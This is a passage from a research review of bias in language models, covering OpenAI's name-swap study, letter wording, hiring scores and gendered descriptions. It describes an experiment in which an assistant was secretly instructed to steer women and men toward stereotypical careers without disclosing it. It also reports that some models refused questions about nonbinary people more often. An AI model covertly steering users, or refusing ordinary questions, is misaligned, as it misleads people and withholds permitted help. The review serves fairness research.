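The researchers also compared models before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding better responses. The longer version of the paper reports that biases were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller afterwards. But a judge designed to identify harmful stereotypes may not detect whether favourable ones have also become rarer. The result applies only to names, and Hofmann and colleagues found no such improvement for dialect.

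### Agreement between the judge and people

To check the judge, Eloundou and colleagues asked people to rate pairs of responses to prompts from public collections of chats. The table shows how closely three possible judges matched the average human rating. Each entry gives the correlation, followed in brackets by how often the judge and the human average agreed in direction.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
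|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 (90%) | 0.82 (87%) | 0.85 (88%) |
| Asian and White | 0.75 (68%) | 0.77 (68%) | 0.77 (62%) |
| Black and White | 0.67 (74%) | 0.66 (46%) | 0.59 (44%) |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 (42%) | 0.69 (58%) | 0.34 (42%) |

As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with people well about gender but poorly about Hispanic and White names. The gender check used only 50 pairs. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o detected harmful racial stereotypes less often than gender stereotypes, but it may have been worse at recognising the racial ones. Eloundou and colleagues conclude that judges from other developers did not agree substantially better with people. That is true for gender, but Llama's correlation for the Hispanic comparison was twice GPT-4o's.

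The judge also needed careful instructions. When the researchers first identified which group had received each response, the judge labelled nearly every difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again when they swapped the groups. They solved this by hiding the groups from the judge. An auditor who doesn't try swapping the groups could easily mistake the judge's oversensitivity for bias in the audited model.

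### Realism and the developer's control

The main strength of the study is that the requests came from real users, so they reflect what people actually ask rather than where a researcher chose to look for stereotypes, such as in prompts about leaders and nurses. However, the replay covers only the first message, so it misses anything that develops later in a conversation. People from different groups may also write differently and ask about different things, and changing the stored name cannot show how a model responds to those differences. Other experiments found large effects of dialect, which suggests that this omission could matter.

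OpenAI also controlled the private chats, the tested models and the main judge. Outside researchers cannot rerun the main analysis without those chats. They can repeat the parts that used public chats, and OpenAI published instructions for simulating a ChatGPT user with any name. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) recommends that developers study how their decisions affect fairness and disclose whom their models serve, or at least reveal enough for others to do this research. An independent group with access to a sample of the private chats could choose its own judge and decide what counts as harmful.

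The results are worth taking seriously despite OpenAI's involvement. The study reports the judge's poor agreement on race, which is unfavourable to OpenAI, and its finding that stories produce the most stereotypes is consistent with outside research. But the headline rate depends heavily on what the judge counts as harmful, and only OpenAI can change that definition and recalculate the rate for private chats.

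### Later reports from OpenAI

OpenAI has continued to use a version of this test. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes conversations in which a user gives a name and then makes a request, such as for a fairy tale. The test has more than 600 prompts, covers only gender and still uses GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-5.4 Thinking performed about as well as GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.1 Thinking, or slightly better. OpenAI included the same evaluation in its system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

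These scores are not directly comparable with the 0.1% from real chats. OpenAI chose prompts that had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini and considers them about ten times harder than ordinary use, so it divides the score by ten to estimate a typical rate. That conversion may not be accurate for a newer model. If GPT-5.4 shows the most bias on different prompts, a test built from GPT-4o mini's failures will understate its bias. Keeping the same judge makes it easier to compare models over time, but the judge will keep missing the same kinds of bias.

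### Communal wording and hireability

A difference in wording can matter even if nobody notices it. *Gender and Letters of Recommendation for Academia* (Madera, Hebl and Martin, 2009) analysed 624 real letters for 194 applicants to junior posts in a US psychology department. Letters for women contained more communal language and letters for men contained more agentic adjectives, even after allowing for differences in publications, honours, teaching experience and other factors. A broader measure of agentic language, which included words about thinking and achievement, did not differ by gender.

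The researchers then replaced names and gendered words and had six psychology professors rate how hireable each applicant seemed. More communal language was associated with lower ratings (coefficient −0.28). Neither agentic language (0.09) nor the applicant's gender (0.04) had a significant relationship with the ratings.

Wan and colleagues cited work by Madera and others to support the idea that agentic wording makes candidates seem more hirable. However, Madera and colleagues found evidence of a penalty for communal wording, not a reward for agentic wording. They suggest that professors may expect every applicant to be agentic, or may have relied on more direct signs of productivity in the letters.

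They also estimated the path from gender to wording to hireability. Men's letters were less communal (−0.28), and communal language predicted lower ratings (−0.26), so the indirect advantage for men was

(−0.28) × (−0.26) ≈ 0.07

This effect is small and did not produce a significant overall difference between men and women. Other qualities of the women's letters may have offset it, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

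The experiment did not assign wording at random. A writer with little to say about an applicant's research may fill the letter with remarks about kindness, so the professors could have been responding to how little the letter said about research. The communal measure also counted references to other people, such as "children" and "colleagues", and did not separate adjectives describing the applicant from those describing someone else. The letters date from 1998 to 2006, and the professors were judging candidates for a research university. Readers hiring a nurse or a primary school teacher might well prefer the same communal words.

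Communal adjectives made up only 0.69% of the average letter, or three or four words in a 500-word letter. A language model that adds one or two of them to a woman's letter could therefore increase its communal content considerably, but showing that these words change readers' decisions would require a randomised experiment.

### Students with a biased assistant

People often edit a model's text or borrow ideas from it, so a stereotype could weaken or disappear before anyone else reads the result. *Contaminated Collaboration* tested this with 123 undergraduates, who each wrote a career plan for an imagined student. The researchers prepared four biographies, each in a male and a female version. Some participants worked without AI, while others used Llama 3.3 70B with one of two hidden instructions. The neutral instruction was to rely only on the person's experience and skills. The biased one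 was to steer men and women towards stereotypical jobs without saying so.

The researchers first had the model write 1,600 essays by itself. The table shows the average share of sentences that LABE's classifier labelled agentic. The last column shows how often the essays recommended an occupation in which more than 60% of US workers have the same gender as the person in the biography.

| Writer | Essays about men | Essays about women | Gap | Stereotypical occupation |
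|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, neutral | 0.610 | 0.591 | 0.019 | 35% |
| Model, biased | 0.631 | 0.288 | 0.343 | 74% |
| Students without AI | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.117 | 45% |
| Students, neutral assistant | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.032 | 39% |
| Students, biased assistant | 0.723 | 0.481 | 0.242 | 71% |

The biased instruction halved the model's agentic language about women and barely changed its language about men. The students' essays showed the same pattern more weakly. The recommended occupations also changed most clearly for women. Students recommended jobs dominated by women in 70% of their essays about women when they used the biased assistant and 15% when they used the neutral one.

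The evidence that the biased assistant widened the agentic gap is stronger in comparison with the neutral assistant than with no assistance. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives a z-score of about 3.2 for the difference in gaps between the biased and neutral assistants. The z-score is only about 1.7 in comparison with students who had no assistance, because those students already wrote less agentically about women. However, essays about women were significantly less agentic with the biased assistant than without AI, and the change in occupations was significant compared with both groups.

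The paper also suggests that a well-configured assistant may reduce people's own stereotyping. The gap was smaller with the neutral assistant than without AI, but the difference was not significant (z ≈ 1.2). The drop in stereotypical occupations from 45% to 39% was not significant either.

None of the students who used an assistant reported noticing anything unusual. Each student wrote about only one person and never saw what the model suggested for the other gender, so a difference would have been hard to notice. The paper takes the result as a sign that students can unknowingly internalise stereotypes, but it measured one essay per student and did not test for a lasting change in belief. Students may just have accepted the job the assistant suggested and written the rest of the essay to fit it.

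The study shows that people can pass on a strong bias from a writing assistant. It doesn't measure how much of an ordinary model's bias they pass on, because both versions of the assistant had special instructions about how to choose careers. Wan and Chang measured gaps of about 5 percentage points in language models' letters, compared with 34 for the biased assistant here. With about 20 essays per gender in each condition, a gap between the students' essays would have to be at least roughly 9 points to be statistically significant, so the design would probably miss an ordinary model's effect.

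### Gender in physical descriptions

Readers can also infer gender from text that never states it. Some guidelines for describing images recommend that a model write "short hair" or "a defined jawline" instead of guessing whether someone is a woman or a man. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) tested whether such phrases are neutral. They collected 316 phrases from language models, people and novels, and asked 304 US participants to rate how likely someone is to say that a woman, a man or a nonbinary person has each attribute, on a seven-point scale. Each participant rated a given phrase for only one of the three genders.

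Participants associated 53% of the phrases (about 167) significantly more with one gender than with the others. If none of the phrases had gendered associations, a significance threshold of 0.05 would produce only about 16 such results. Among the phrases that people wrote, those more strongly associated with women tended to be less associated with men (a correlation of −0.61), but among phrases from novels the correlation was positive (0.27).

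A phrase that people often use about women doesn't necessarily indicate that someone is a woman, because people may use it just as often about men, so the comparison between genders matters more than any single rating. The participants reported what people generally say, so their ratings may reflect knowledge of stereotypes more than their own beliefs. They also read each phrase in isolation, whereas a reader who sees "a defined jawline" in a story about a named person will have other clues to that person's gender.

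The researchers put the same questions to 16 models. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to the human ratings, with an average correlation of 0.67, while GPT-OSS-20B had a correlation of 0.17. The models' ratings clustered around the middle of the scale, and most models matched the human ratings less closely for associations with men than for associations with women. Some models, particularly Gemini 3 Flash and several open models trained to follow instructions, declined to answer more often when the question concerned nonbinary people.

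A language model's ratings of how gendered a description seems would probably understate the strongest associations, because the models avoided the ends of the scale. People's ratings are a better standard, at least for readers in the country where the researchers collected them.

### Vocabulary and hiring scores

Hiring tests often find that models rate women higher than men as job candidates, which may seem surprising if models describe women as less agentic. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format, each shown with 12 women's and 12 men's names. Women scored 0.162 points higher on a ten-point scale, equivalent to one extra point on about one résumé in six. The difference was largest for GPT-4o and not significant for Llama 3.3 70B. Removing the names eliminated nearly all of the advantage,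 but telling the models to ignore gender made no meaningful difference.

Hoffstedde and colleagues cite three earlier studies that also found models favouring women, including one by Rozado that covered 22 models and 70 professions. They also cite an exception, in which ChatGPT reproduced the gendered framing of job advertisements when it screened résumés. The general pattern may exist because developers have overcorrected for discrimination against women, much as Törnberg suggests they have for Black names.

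Higher scores for women are consistent with the differences in wording, because an overall score can hide different judgments about different traits. Suppose a model rates Laura 6 out of 10 for agency and 9 for warmth, and David 8 for agency and 6 for warmth. If the two traits count equally, Laura's overall score is 7.5 and David's is 7. If agency counts for 80% of the score, as it might for a leadership job, the same ratings give Laura 6.6 and David 7.6, so David becomes the preferred candidate.

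The tasks also differ. In a hiring test, the model reads a finished résumé and gives a score. When it writes a letter, it chooses which qualities to mention, and someone else makes the decision after seeing the letter but not the score the model would have given. Hiring scores and written text can show different results for the same model. Llama 3.3 70B had no significant gender difference in its baseline hiring scores, yet people judged its messages to women as warmer and its messages to men as more direct.

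Models can favour women in one decision about a candidate but not in another. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked models separately how qualified an applicant was, whether to hire them and how much to pay them. On average, the models were 14.46% more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé and rated women as more qualified, but most recommended lower pay for women. The models included Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are much older than the paper. Most of the pay gaps were small. Mistral's reached 11 cents on the dollar in consulting with one version of the prompt, but was below 3 cents across all industries.

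A higher score does not excuse the wording either. A woman whose reference letter describes her as helpful but not decisive gains nothing when another company's model scores a different woman a fraction of a point higher. If models favour women over men with identical résumés, that is unfair to some men and does not improve a weak letter. A female applicant's high score also does not help an older woman whose care summary leaves out her illnesses.
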